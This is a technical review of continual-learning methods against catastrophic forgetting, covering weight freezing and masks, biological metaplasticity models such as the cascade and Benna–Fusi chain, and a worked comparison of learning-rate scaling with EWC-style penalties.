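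| Method | Accuracy, new classes | Learning, new classes | Backward transfer, new classes | Accuracy, similar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 42.8% | −3.6 | −12.3 | 85.3% |
| Penalty with SPG's importance | 54.6% | +5.2 | −8.9 | 85.5% |
| HAT | 55.4% | −2.7 | 0.0 | 82.3% |
| WSN | 60.7% | +2.7 | 0.0 | 84.9% |
| SPG | 61.8% | +7.5 | −4.0 | 87.4% |

SPG forgot a little but learned new tasks better than the methods that freeze. It also did better than a penalty that used the same importance values. Its lead over WSN comes mainly from the longest sequence, 100 tasks from ImageNet, where it scored 58.1% and WSN scored 51.9%. WSN was slightly ahead on both CIFAR-100 sequences, so freezing can be competitive while the network still has spare capacity. The near-equal scores of MAS-Fix and MAS-LR on brain scans suggest that, in short sequences, freezing may not differ much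 from lowering the learning rate.

### Results in 2026

*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) improves the choice of what to freeze. Its method, SNV, scores each filter by its Shapley value, which is the filter's average contribution to accuracy when it joins a random group of other filters. Suppose either of two filters alone raises accuracy by 10 points, and both together also raise it by 10. Removing just one from the full network changes nothing, so a simple removal test would give each a value of zero. Each filter's Shapley value is 5 points. Computing these values exactly would take too many tests to be practical, so SNV estimates them by sampling. After each task, it freezes the filters with the highest values.

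The researchers split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 10, 20 or 50 tasks.

| Method | 10 tasks | 20 tasks | 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNV, task known | 57.8% | 50.5% | 40.2% |
| WSN, task known | 48.7% | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| SNV, task unknown | 41.3% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

When the network knew the task, both methods had zero forgetting, so the drop from 57.8% to 40.2% comes entirely from learning each task less well, even though choosing among 20 classes should be easier than choosing among 100. The smaller amount of data in each task may explain some of the drop, but we would also expect a drop if the network were running out of free filters.

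When the task was unknown, EWC reached only 7.5% accuracy on ten tasks. DyTox, a method that stores 20,000 images for replay, reached 40.2%. SNV's lead over DyTox is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives SNV's accuracy as 39.4%. SNV took 47 hours to train, compared with 19 for EWC and 95 for DyTox.

### Knowing which mask to use

Masks suit task-incremental learning because the task label is given at test time and determines which mask to apply. The other settings do not provide this label, so PackNet and HAT cannot select which weights or units to switch on without some other way to identify the task.

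One reply is to infer the task from the input. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) introduced SupSup, which keeps a network's random initial weights and learns only a mask for each task. At test time, it blends the outputs from all the masks and calculates which masks would make the blended prediction more confident if they had more influence. It discards the worse half and repeats, so finding one mask among 64 takes six steps. *Powerpropagation* (2021) uses the same technique but warns that networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, which can lead to choosing the wrong mask. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) keeps HAT's masks but predicts the task with a likelihood ratio.

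*SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) freezes a single region that all tasks share, instead of using separate masks. It puts a penalty on the weights near this region and leaves the rest free. At test time, a statistical classifier that models the mean and spread of each class's features replaces the output layer. The paper reports a 6% improvement over the strongest baselines on class-incremental TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with over 60% of the weights still available for later tasks. Some of this gain may come from the new classifier, which could help even without freezing.

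### Running out of free weights

A network of fixed size eventually runs out of weights to freeze. This problem differs from the gradual loss of the ability to learn, which can affect even networks with no frozen weights. In Konishi and colleagues' 100-task sequence, HAT had frozen 99.8% of the weights by the halfway point, while SPG had completely blocked only 6.3% by the end.

Freezing fewer weights per task delays running out of free ones. Mallya and Lazebnik found that pruning 90% of a new task's weights raised the error on cars only from 15.8% to 17.8%. At that rate, 19% of the network would still be free after ten tasks, instead of 4%. Chen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Redundancy-Free Sub-networks in Continual Learning*, argue that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Their method learns a noisy multiplier for each weight and keeps the weight if the multiplier's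 mean exceeds its standard deviation, much as UCB-P uses the signal-to-noise ratio. On CIFAR-100, the method needed 70% fewer weights than WSN and was 1.7% more accurate.

Another option is to let frozen weights move again. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) recalculates the frozen set at regular intervals during fine-tuning and releases weights that have become redundant. AdaHAT, from Wang and colleagues, replaces HAT's zero rate with a very small one:

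rate factor = r / (n + r)

Each of the connection's two units was used by some number of earlier tasks, and n is the smaller of those two numbers. The value of r rises as the current task claims fewer unused units, so protection weakens when the network is nearly full. With the recommended settings, the factor for a connection with n = 1 is at most about 0.00001.

On 20 Permuted MNIST tasks, AdaHAT reached an average accuracy of 79.9% and HAT reached 67.6%. HAT forgot almost nothing, but its accuracy on new tasks was 30.5 points below that of separate networks. AdaHAT lost 14.7 points to forgetting but was only 2.5 points below the separate networks on new tasks. With 50 tasks, HAT was slightly ahead until about the eighth task. By then it had used nearly all its free weights, and its average accuracy fell sharply afterward.

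These tests probably understate how well HAT can perform. The network was small, and the penalty for using new units was at the bottom of the range that Serrà and colleagues recommend, which lets each task use more of the network. AdaHAT's tiny rates are also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues scale the gradients but train with Adam. Adam normally cancels a constant factor, unless the gradients are so small that its constant ε dominates. This may be why AdaHAT works best at such an extreme setting.

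### Old tasks that cannot improve

Freezing weights also keeps an old task from benefiting from later ones. In Konishi and colleagues' experiments on similar tasks, later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.8 points with SPG and by 0.8 with no protection. With HAT and WSN the change was zero by design, and both ended with lower accuracy than the unprotected network.

New tasks can still use what the frozen weights have learned. WSN learned the similar tasks 6.4 points better than separate networks did, close to SPG's 7.3, so most of its gap to SPG comes from old tasks that did not improve. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) tries to improve both new and old tasks by combining task masks with orthogonal updates, which move weights in directions that should not disturb earlier tasks. With frozen weights, accuracy on an old task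 can't rise or fall, which Mallya and Lazebnik see as an advantage when someone has to guarantee a specific level of performance on that task.

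## Metaplasticity: how a synapse's history changes its capacity to learn

The brain faces a similar problem, because it stores new memories in synapses (the connections between nerve cells) that already hold old ones. A synapse's strength corresponds roughly to a network's weight. Activity in the two cells it connects can strengthen or weaken a synapse for hours or longer, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. In 1996, Wickliffe Abraham and Mark Bear introduced the term metaplasticity for the way a synapse's earlier activity changes how later activity will alter its strength. According to the Slovak Academy of Sciences' *Metaplasticity and the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem*, earlier activity can affect the direction, size or duration of later changes.

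In a 2005 laboratory study cited in *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021), O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang found that synapses become harder to weaken after a long series of strengthening events. Two synapses of equal strength can therefore react differently to the same stimulation. Metaplasticity can also make synapses easier to change. Rearing animals without light lowers the threshold for strengthening synapses in the visual cortex, and exposure to light can raise it again.

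### A threshold that keeps firing stable

The best-known early model of metaplasticity has little to do with protecting memories. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed it in 1982, and it bears their initials, BCM. In its usual form, a synapse's strength w changes according to

w ← w + η · x · y(y − θ)

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and θ is a threshold. Activity above θ strengthens the synapse and activity below it weakens the synapse. The threshold slides: it rises when the receiving neuron has recently been very active and falls when it has been quiet. Suppose y is 5. If θ is 4, then y(y − θ) is 5 and the synapse gets stronger. If a busy period has raised θ to 6, the same activity gives −5 and the synapse gets weaker.

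The sliding threshold prevents a runaway loop in which stronger synapses make a neuron fire more and the extra firing strengthens them further. Zenke and Laborieux describe it as a way to keep the neuron's firing rate stable. All of a neuron's synapses share one threshold, so it can't selectively protect the few that hold an old memory. Experimenters found some evidence for such a threshold, but also many kinds of metaplasticity that affect single synapses, and models of memory build on these single-synapse kinds.

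### Why simple synapses forget quickly

Memory models from the 1980s suggested that synapses didn't need any such complexity. In those models, a network's memory capacity grew in proportion to its number of synapses, but only because synaptic strengths could grow without limit. This flaw became clear around 1990, when Daniel Amit led a project to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store practically nothing. The strengths of biological synapses are limited too. Fusi cites an estimate of at most 26 distinguishable strengths, and *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* lists several experiments that suggest there are only a few.

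Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, analyse a synapse that is either strong or weak. Each new memory calls for a random pattern of strengthening and weakening across N synapses, and each synapse responds with probability q. They measure a memory by its signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far its pattern stands out from the random fluctuations that other memories cause. After t further events, this ratio is about

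q√N · e^(−qt)

The signal-to-noise ratio starts at q√N because storing the memory changes about qN synapses, while the noise is proportional to √N. It decays exponentially because a two-state synapse keeps no trace of its past once a later event has reset it. The memory becomes undetectable when the ratio falls to 1, after ln(q√N)/q events.

The table applies these formulas to a million synapses, with one event every five seconds. Two unrelated neurons that each fire twice a second would fire close enough together to trigger plasticity about that often.

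| q | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime in events | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 | 35 seconds |
| 0.1 | 100 | 46 | 4 minutes |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 | 19 minutes |
| 0.0027 | 2.7 | 368 | 31 minutes |

The probability q acts as a learning rate, and the last row uses the value of q that gives the longest lifetime. With a lower q, memories last longer but start out weaker. Adding synapses barely extends the lifetime if q stays at 1, since a billion synapses would raise it only from 35 to 52 seconds.

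Giving each synapse m strengths instead of two can multiply the lifetime by up to m², but the lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of N. Most of this improvement disappears if strengthening is somewhat more common than weakening, or the reverse. Storing each memory in only a few synapses also reduces overwriting, though each memory then holds less information.

### The cascade model

The solution that Fusi and colleagues propose is to let each synapse's history determine its own q. In their cascade model, a synapse still has only two strengths, but each strength comes with several hidden levels. The levels don't affect the signal that the synapse transmits, only how easily it switches:

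1. When an event calls for the opposite strength, a synapse at level 1 always switches. At level 2 it switches with probability 1/2, at level 3 with probability 1/4, and so on, with an adjustment at the last level.
2. When an event calls for the strength the synapse already has, it may move one level deeper. The probability is 1 from level 1, 1/2 from level 2 and 1/4 from level 3.
3. A synapse that switches always starts at level 1 of its new strength.

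A strong synapse takes an average of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 strengthening events in a row to reach level 4. A single weakening event then has only a 1 in 8 chance of switching it, but would certainly switch a strong synapse at level 1. After five weakening events, there is still a 51% chance that the level 4 synapse has never switched. If it does switch, it loses all its protection at once, because it lands at level 1 and the next strengthening event will switch it back.

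At any time, a population contains synapses at every level. The shallow ones record new memories strongly and the deep ones retain old memories, so the memory trace fades as a power of time instead of exponentially, roughly as t^(−3/4) in the simulations of Fusi and colleagues. For a million synapses with 12 levels, the formula they fitted to the simulations gives an initial signal-to-noise ratio of 200 and a lifetime of about 1,200 events, or just over an hour and a half. The best simple synapses start at a ratio of 2.7 and last 31 minutes. The paper's figure of 14 hours for a million synapses leaves out the constants in the fitted formula.

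Much of the benefit comes from having a range of rates. Fusi notes that if simple synapses have different, fixed values of q, their memory lifetime grows with N as it does in the cascade model. Letting synapses move between levels makes the memory trace considerably stronger but doesn't change how its lifetime scales.

### A chain of hidden variables

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, found a way to improve the scaling. They describe a synapse as a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker, u₁, is the synapse's strength. Strengthening adds liquid to this beaker and weakening removes some. The other levels are hidden, and liquid flows between neighbouring beakers until they even out:

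Cₖ · duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)

Here Cₖ is the base area of beaker k and gₖ is the width of the tube from beaker k to the next one. The last beaker also leaks slowly. Each beaker has twice the base area of the one before it and each tube is half as wide as the previous one, so levels further along the chain change much more slowly. Each additional beaker makes the longest timescale four times as long, and ten beakers cover about two million updates.

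Two beakers with areas 1 and 2 show how this produces metaplasticity. Suppose two synapses both have a strength of 1. One was strengthened only recently, so its hidden level is still 0. The other has been strong for a long time, so its hidden level is also 1. A weakening event then removes one unit of liquid from the first beaker of each synapse, and both strengths fall to 0. The recently strengthened synapse stays at 0, but in the other, liquid flows back from the hidden beaker until both levels reach 2/3. Benna and Fusi saw the same effect in a longer chain, where weakening lasted after 5 strengthening events but was only temporary after 50. This matches the laboratory finding of O'Connor and colleagues.

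The design is meant to produce a memory trace that fades as 1/√t, where t is the memory's age. A synapse's strength is a sum of past changes, each multiplied by a factor that shrinks with age, and its variance depends on the sum of the squares of those factors. If the factor is 1/√t, its square is 1/t, and the sum of the squares grows only logarithmically. With any slower power-law decay, the changes would accumulate too fast for a synapse with a limited range.

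A row of identical beakers also gives a 1/√t decay, but covering long lifetimes would take an unrealistic number of them. Merging them into progressively larger beakers means fewer are needed, but speeds up the decay to 1/t. Narrowing the tubes then slows it back to 1/√t.

The table compares how the models scale with the number of synapses N.

| Model | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Decay | Memory lifetime |
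| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple synapses, q = 1 | √N | exponential | log N |
| Simple synapses, best q for lifetime | does not grow with N | exponential | √N |
| Cascade | nearly √N | about 1/t | about √N |
| Chain of variables | about √N | about 1/√t | nearly N |

The cascade entries follow Fusi's review. In the original simulations, decay was slightly slower and lifetimes grew as N^(2/3) over the range tested. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* attributes the slow forgetting in both complex models to the fact that a synapse stores its tendency to change as well as its strength.

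These results come from a favourable test, in which the memories are random and unrelated and an ideal observer can read every synapse directly. Benna and Fusi found that the chain tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but that its performance drops drastically if strengthening and weakening are not balanced.

The cascade model is closer to rate scaling than the chain model is, because a deep synapse is less likely to change at all. In the chain, a new event changes the strength by the full amount, and the hidden variables then pull it back. This makes the chain more like a penalty method, but its anchors keep moving, span many timescales and don't depend on importance.

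### Synapses with error bars

A third model explains metaplasticity as statistical inference. Aitchison, Pouget and Latham (2014), in *Probabilistic Synapses*, propose that a synapse stores an estimate of its best strength together with the uncertainty of that estimate, in effect putting error bars on its weight. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, which introduced MESU, gives the model's update rules for the mean μ and the variance σ²:

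change in μ = −(σ²/s²) · x · f − (μ − μ₀)/τ

change in σ² = −(σ⁴/s²) · x² − 2(σ² − σ₀²)/τ

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, f is a noisy feedback signal with variance s², and μ₀ and σ₀² are the prior mean and variance. As in Bayesian gradient descent, the variance acts as the learning rate.

The terms with τ make both values drift slowly back to the prior. When the sending neuron is silent, x is zero and only this drift remains, so the synapse gradually becomes more plastic. This makes sense if the best strength changes over time, because old evidence becomes less reliable. But μ drifts too, so an unused memory will fade even if nothing overwrites it.

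Aitchison and colleagues add a second hypothesis, that a synapse's strength varies more from one signal to the next when its uncertainty is higher. If so, experimenters could measure uncertainty through variability. Together, the two hypotheses predict that more variable synapses learn faster, and that synapses from busier neurons vary less because each signal brings some evidence about the right strength. The MESU paper reports that the model compares favourably with electrical recordings from neurons.

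However, synapses could show both patterns without doing inference. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy efficient synapses* (2023) derives the same two predictions from the assumption that synapses save energy. Reliable transmission takes more energy, so an efficient brain would make a synapse precise only where precision matters. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether later brain areas use the information about uncertainty. Under either explanation, these predictions are about how synapses learn and vary, not whether old memories survive new learning.

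### Complex synapses in learning agents

Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, tested the chain model on tasks where updates are non-random and related to each other. In a reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, they replaced each parameter with a Benna–Fusi chain. The agent uses the first variable in each chain to choose actions, and ordinary learning updates change that variable. The chain doesn't require task boundaries or an estimate of importance.

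The first agents learned to find a reward that moved between two opposite corners of a 10 × 10 grid every 10,000 episodes. A standard agent took a long time to relearn the route after every move because it had learned to go the other way. Agents with three variables per parameter also struggled at the first move, but adapted much faster after later ones because their hidden variables still held a record of the other corner's value. The agent that found the moved reward fastest passed changes down the chain only for recently used parameters.

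The researchers then trained a neural network alternately on Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Catcher, where it catches falling objects. Each period lasted 20,000 episodes, and the agent discarded its stored experiences whenever the task changed. The standard network learned Cart-Pole at first, but after training on Catcher it often failed to relearn Cart-Pole within a whole period. The network with 30 variables per weight relearned Cart-Pole quickly every time. It was sometimes slower to learn Catcher in the first few periods, but later relearned it faster than any of the standard networks.

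The chain might have helped only by slowing learning down, so Kaplanis and colleagues ran the standard network with several learning rates, from 0.001 down to 0.000001. None matched the chain's performance, which is good evidence that the chain does more than lower the learning rate of the whole network. All the networks were trained with Adam, so each weight already had its own effective rate. However, the comparison did not include a method that lowers the rates of important weights, or a penalty method such as EWC. It also measured how quickly the agents relearned a task, so it doesn't show how well they could still perform it before retraining.

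Forgetting can also occur within a single task. An agent that has become good at Cart-Pole rarely sees the pole tilt far, so it can forget how to recover when that happens. Agents normally avoid this by replaying stored experiences. When the researchers removed replay, no standard network learned to play Cart-Pole consistently well, while the network with chains learned to play perfectly in most runs. On Catcher, where the agent keeps seeing varied situations, both kinds of network succeeded and the standard one learned slightly faster.

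The tests were small, with three runs per agent. Storing 30 variables per weight takes far more memory than EWC's three values, though training took only 1.5 to 2 times as long as usual. In early trials on Atari games with larger networks, the agents with chains struggled to reach the scores of standard agents, and Kaplanis and colleagues did not know why.

### Where the analogy with rate scaling breaks down

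In both metaplasticity and rate scaling, each connection stores something besides its strength that controls how it will change. Methods for continual learning have so far used only some of the forms of metaplasticity that biologists know. Most rate-scaling methods can only reduce plasticity or let it return to normal, whereas the BCM threshold can turn strengthening into weakening, and a lack of visual experience can make synapses easier to strengthen.

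Even the cascade model differs from rate scaling, because it protects a synapse in only one direction. A deep synapse resists a change to the opposite strength, but further events in the same direction push it deeper. Rate scaling usually slows a weight equally in both directions. Laborieux and colleagues kept the cascade's asymmetry when they adapted the idea to networks with binary weights.

The signals that control plasticity also differ. EWC's importance values depend on the predictions of the whole network, and Zenke and Laborieux find it difficult to see how a real synapse could compute them. Synaptic intelligence is more plausible. Under plain gradient descent, its running total for each weight is proportional to the sum of that weight's squared changes, which a synapse could in principle track from its own changes alone. But those changes would still have to follow the gradient of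 a loss. There is no established account of how the brain could compute that gradient, and researchers are still looking for biologically plausible versions of backpropagation, the algorithm artificial networks use.

The cascade model needs no loss, so it measures importance differently from EWC. When a weight has settled at the bottom of a steep valley in the loss, random batches push it left and right about equally often. The steepness makes these pushes large, so EWC would give the weight high importance. But a cascade synapse that received the same pushes would keep switching and stay near level 1, where it has no protection.

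Zenke and Laborieux report that attempts to use the cascade model in deep networks have had limited success. They suggest this may be because training violates the model's assumptions, since updates to a weight do not balance out and the things a network learns are related. The theoretical memory lifetimes are therefore a poor guide to how long a trained network would remember a task. Kaplanis and colleagues provide more relevant evidence for the chain model, but only on simple tasks.

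### Evidence from animals

The strongest evidence that brains retain skills by protecting particular synapses comes from mice. In introducing EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which learning a new skill enlarged some dendritic spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive signals. The enlarged spines persisted while the mice learned other tasks, and when researchers selectively erased them, the mice lost the skill. The skill therefore depended on those synapses, but the experiments don't establish why they lasted. Earlier learning may have made them less plastic, or the brain may have kept restoring them.

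Replay is one way to restore them. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus, a brain region that learns quickly, stores new experiences and replays them to the cortex, which learns more slowly. Animals could therefore remember old tasks for much the same reason as a network trained on stored examples. Synaptic and replay mechanisms may also work together, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone how much each contributes.

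Studies of human forgetting offer weaker support. People's memories tend to fade as a power of time, as both the cascade and chain models predict, whereas simple synapses would produce exponential forgetting. But the measured rate of decay varies a lot between experiments. People also rehearse memories and connect them to what they already know, while the models assume random memories stored only once.

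Benna and Fusi propose a more direct test. Experimenters would strengthen and weaken a single synapse in random order about 1,000 times, and measure how much its present strength depends on its past strength. Under the chain model, this dependence should fall in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of elapsed time. Under models with faster forgetting, it should fall more steeply and along a curve. The strengthening and weakening stimuli would have to be equally effective, and calibrating them might take as long as the experiment itself. A positive result would support the chain model as a description of one synapse, but to find out whether an animal's old memories depend on metaplasticity, researchers would still need to interfere with it in a living animal.

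## Does a smaller step protect as a penalty does?

EWC lets an important weight move and then pulls it back, as the hidden variables do in Benna and Fusi's chain, while rate scaling makes the weight move more slowly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe EWC as a way of decreasing the plasticity of important weights, which could also describe rate scaling. Some algebra and two small examples show when slowing a weight protects an old task as well as pulling it back does.

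### The first step under a penalty

For a single weight θ with importance F, the gradient of the EWC penalty is λF(θ − θ*). Training on a new task starts at the anchor θ*, where this gradient is zero, so the first step is the same as with no protection, however large λ is. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* lists this among the weaknesses of EWC, but notes that later steps usually bring the important weights back. Rate scaling protects a weight starting with the first step, because its factor doesn't depend on how far the weight has moved.

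The effect also occurs in real networks. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) measured accuracy throughout training instead of only at the end of each task. With both EWC and SI, accuracy on old tasks dropped just after a new task began and then partly recovered. The paper calls this temporary loss the stability gap. Replay has the same problem, because a network that has already learned its stored examples gets almost no gradient from them at first. In one replay test, each task rotated the MNIST digits further. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final average accuracy by only 6.6 points, but the lowest accuracy on old tasks during training fell from 94.3% to 69.2%.

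A better approximation of the old loss would not remove the gap. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found a severe drop in performance even when the network trained on all the old data together with the new. This supports part of the case for rate scaling, namely that how the optimizer takes its steps matters as well as which loss it minimizes.

After the first step, a penalty can also pull too hard. If the new loss is flat, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its anchor by 1 − ηλF, so the distance shrinks only if ηλF is below 2. If the new loss has steepness c₂, the condition becomes η(c₂ + λF) < 2.

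Kutalev and Lapina (2021), in *Stabilizing Elastic Weight Consolidation method in practical ML tasks*, found that convolutional and self-attention layers contain a few weights whose importance is several orders of magnitude above the layer's average. To keep these weights stable, they replaced λF with λF/(1 + ηλF), so that the penalty can't pull a weight past its anchor in one step. With Fisher importance, the standard and stabilized penalties both reached 95.1% accuracy on ten Permuted MNIST tasks. On four tasks with a convolutional network, they reached 58.5% and 58.7%, respectively. The change therefore had no clear effect on accuracy. However, both versions used the best λ from a search and trained with Adam, which limits the size of each step, so the test gives little evidence of how often instability occurs with plain SGD.

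### A penalty whose anchor keeps moving

Rate scaling turns out to be a penalty of an unusual kind. An ordinary gradient step uses the slope at the weight's current position. An implicit step uses the slope at the position where the weight will land. Suppose the anchor moves to the current weight θ before every step, and the penalty's slope is implicit while the new task's gradient g is calculated as usual:

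θ_new = θ − η[g + λF(θ_new − θ)]

Collecting the terms in θ_new gives

θ_new = θ − η/(1 + ηλF) · g

This is exactly rate scaling. The factor 1/(1 + ηλF) is the same curve as in Leon's rule, with ηλ in place of κ. Bayesian gradient descent is based on a similar argument, with an anchor that moves after every batch.

*Natural Way to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kutalev, 2020) used the same curve to introduce weight velocity attenuation (WVA). It described WVA as the limiting case of applying EWC to every batch as if it were a separate dataset. With one step per batch, this is true only if the step is implicit. An ordinary step would start at the new anchor, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the method would reduce to plain gradient descent.

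The moving anchor is also the main weakness, because it limits the length of each step but not the total distance a weight moves after a thousand steps in the same direction. A fixed anchor limits how far the weight can end up from its old value.

The derivation also shows that the same λ has different effects in the two methods. With η = 0.1 and λF = 9, a fixed-anchor penalty removes 90% of a weight's distance from its anchor at every step. The rate method multiplies the weight's learning rate by 1/1.9, which leaves it at 53% of normal. Cutting the rate tenfold would need ηλF = 9, far above the stability limit of 2 for an ordinary penalty step. An experiment that gives both methods the same λ therefore doesn't compare them at equal strength.

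### One weight: the end points differ

Suppose the old loss is ½·9θ² and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)². The weight starts at 0, the optimum for the old task, and the learning rate η is 0.1. With F = 9 and λ = 1, the penalty equals the old loss. Its slope cancels the slope of the new loss when 9θ = 1 − θ, so the weight settles at 0.1, which it reaches in one step with these numbers.

Now remove the penalty and cut the learning rate tenfold instead. After n steps the weight is at 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

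| Method | Weight | Old loss | New loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty, after 1 step or more | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.405 |
| Tenfold lower rate, 10 steps | 0.096 | 0.041 | 0.409 |
| Tenfold lower rate, 100 steps | 0.63 | 1.81 | 0.067 |
| Tenfold lower rate, 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 4.50 | 0.000 |

After 10 steps, lowering the learning rate and adding a penalty give almost the same result. After 1,000 steps with the lower learning rate, the loss on the old task is as high as it would be after ordinary training.

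Lowering the learning rate of important weights doesn't move the minima of the new task's loss, so with long enough training, the network can still forget catastrophically at any rate above zero. *Natural continual learning* (Kao, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about methods that shorten steps in directions that matter to old tasks.

With only one weight, lowering the learning rate has about the same effect as training for less time. A hundred steps at a tenth of the normal rate take the weight to 0.63, and ten steps at the normal rate take it to 0.65. Rate scaling can do more than shorten training only if other weights can learn the new task instead.

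### Two weights: slowing one changes the solution

Let the old loss be ½·9a² and the new loss ½(a + b − 1)². The old task depends only on a. Any a and b that add up to 1 solve the new task, and a = 0, b = 1 solves both. Both weights start at 0, and η is again 0.1. The table shows the value of a, which should stay close to 0.

| Steps | Plain descent | Tenfold lower rate on a | Penalty, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
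| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.000 |
| Old loss at the end | 1.125 | 0.037 | 0.000 |

In plain gradient descent, a and b receive the same gradient and share the change equally. If a's learning rate is a tenth of b's, b makes ten-elevenths of the change, and the old loss ends about 30 times lower. Further training doesn't raise the old loss, because the new loss is zero and leaves no gradient. The penalty protects the old task better, because it returns a to its original value.

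Here too, the penalty doesn't limit the first step, so *a* jumps to 0.1, as it does under plain descent, before the penalty pulls it back. Rate scaling keeps *a* closer to its old value for the first seven steps, after which the penalty keeps it closer.

This example follows a general rule for linear models that have more weights than they need to fit the new data and train on squared error. If each weight has a rate factor gᵢ, gradient descent with a stable step size ends at the perfect solution with the smallest value of

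Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² / gᵢ

With gᵢ = 1/(1 + κΩᵢ), where Ωᵢ is importance, this becomes Σᵢ (1 + κΩᵢ)(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², a quadratic penalty with a fixed anchor, much like EWC's. In this case rate scaling does act as a penalty anchored to the old task, but only to choose among solutions that suit the new task equally well, so it never worsens the result on the new task to protect the old one.

Rate scaling therefore works only if training is short enough that important weights don't move far, or if the network has enough spare capacity to learn the new task mainly with other weights. Otherwise, any rate above zero eventually leads to forgetting.

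A penalty has no such requirement in these examples, but the examples are unusually easy for a penalty because it matches the old loss exactly and the combined loss has no poor local minima. Kao and colleagues built a small example in which the penalty is still exact but the new loss has more than one minimum. Gradient descent on the combined loss can then settle in a minimum where the network has forgotten the old task, because the early steps led it there.

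### How closely short training matches a penalty

Short training can substitute fairly well for a penalty. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) compared two learners on a long sequence of linear regression tasks. One minimized each task's loss plus a penalty on the weights' distance from their previous values, with the same strength for every weight. The other had no penalty and took a fixed number of gradient steps per task.

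They proved that, when the correct weights for each task are drawn at random from one distribution, the second learner's error matches that of the best-tuned penalty up to a difference of order 1/T, where T is the number of tasks. For this to hold, the step size must be well chosen, and should shrink roughly in proportion to ln T/T. For example, the best step size for 1,000 tasks is about 3% of the best for 10. In simulations with 80 weights, 50 examples per task and 20 steps per task, the two learners had matching errors.

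The two learners can have equal average error and still end with different weights. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) describes an earlier result that a penalty can reproduce the exact path of a learner with a limited number of steps, but only if the penalty is tailored to each task using precise knowledge of its data. An equal penalty on every weight does not reproduce that path.

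Karpel and Soudry's unpenalized learner uses one rate for all weights, so their theorem doesn't show that importance-based rates match EWC. But it does support the idea that limiting how far weights move in each task can protect against forgetting as a penalty does. Their rule has a rough counterpart in WVA. If a weight is equally important to every task, its accumulated importance grows in proportion to T, so its learning rate eventually falls as 1/T. This may explain why the best λ in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* hardly depended on the number of tasks.

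### Slowing and pulling back together

The strengths of the two approaches are complementary, so Kao and colleagues combined them in a method called natural continual learning (NCL). At each step, NCL looks for the change that most reduces the penalized loss, while limiting the length of the step in a way that counts movement of important weights more heavily. For a single weight with accumulated importance Λ, the update is

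θ ← θ − γ[g/Λ + (θ − θ*)]

where γ is a learning rate. The first term in the brackets is rate scaling and the second is the pull towards the anchor. The resting points are those of the penalized loss, so long training doesn't undo the protection.

An implicit penalty step with a fixed anchor has the same two parts:

θ_new = θ − [ηg + ηλF(θ − θ*)] / (1 + ηλF)

Dropping the anchor term leaves only rate scaling. In the two-weight example, setting ηλF to 9 for weight a gives the same tenfold cut as before. With the anchor term kept, a never exceeds 0.01 and returns to 0 as training continues. An ordinary penalty step of the same strength would be unstable.

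The drawback is that the network must store the anchors again, which AR1* avoided. In tests on feedforward and recurrent networks, NCL outperformed both ordinary penalties and methods that only restrict the direction of updates. NCL also tracks how weights within a layer act together, so these results don't show how well a simple weight-by-weight combination would work.

### What undoes the protection in practice

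The derivations assume plain gradient descent. Other optimizers can cancel a lower rate or bypass it.

With Adam, a constant factor has to multiply the optimizer's finished step, because it cancels out if it multiplies the gradient. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* compared the two options on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, using the best λ for each version. The choice made no difference with SGD, but with Adam, accuracy fell much further when the factor multiplied the gradient.

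The cancellation can be gradual, so short tests can miss it. Suppose the gradients for an important weight are multiplied by 0.1 when a new task begins, and are otherwise as large as the old ones. If Adam keeps its running averages (with the default β₂ = 0.999), the weight soon slows to about 10% of its normal speed, but recovers to 16% after 1,000 updates, 41% after 3,000 and 78% after 5,000. If the programmer resets the averages at the start of the task, the weight has no protection even on the first step. Zenke and colleagues reset Adam between tasks on Split MNIST and the CIFAR sequence, but got better results on Permuted MNIST by keeping its state.

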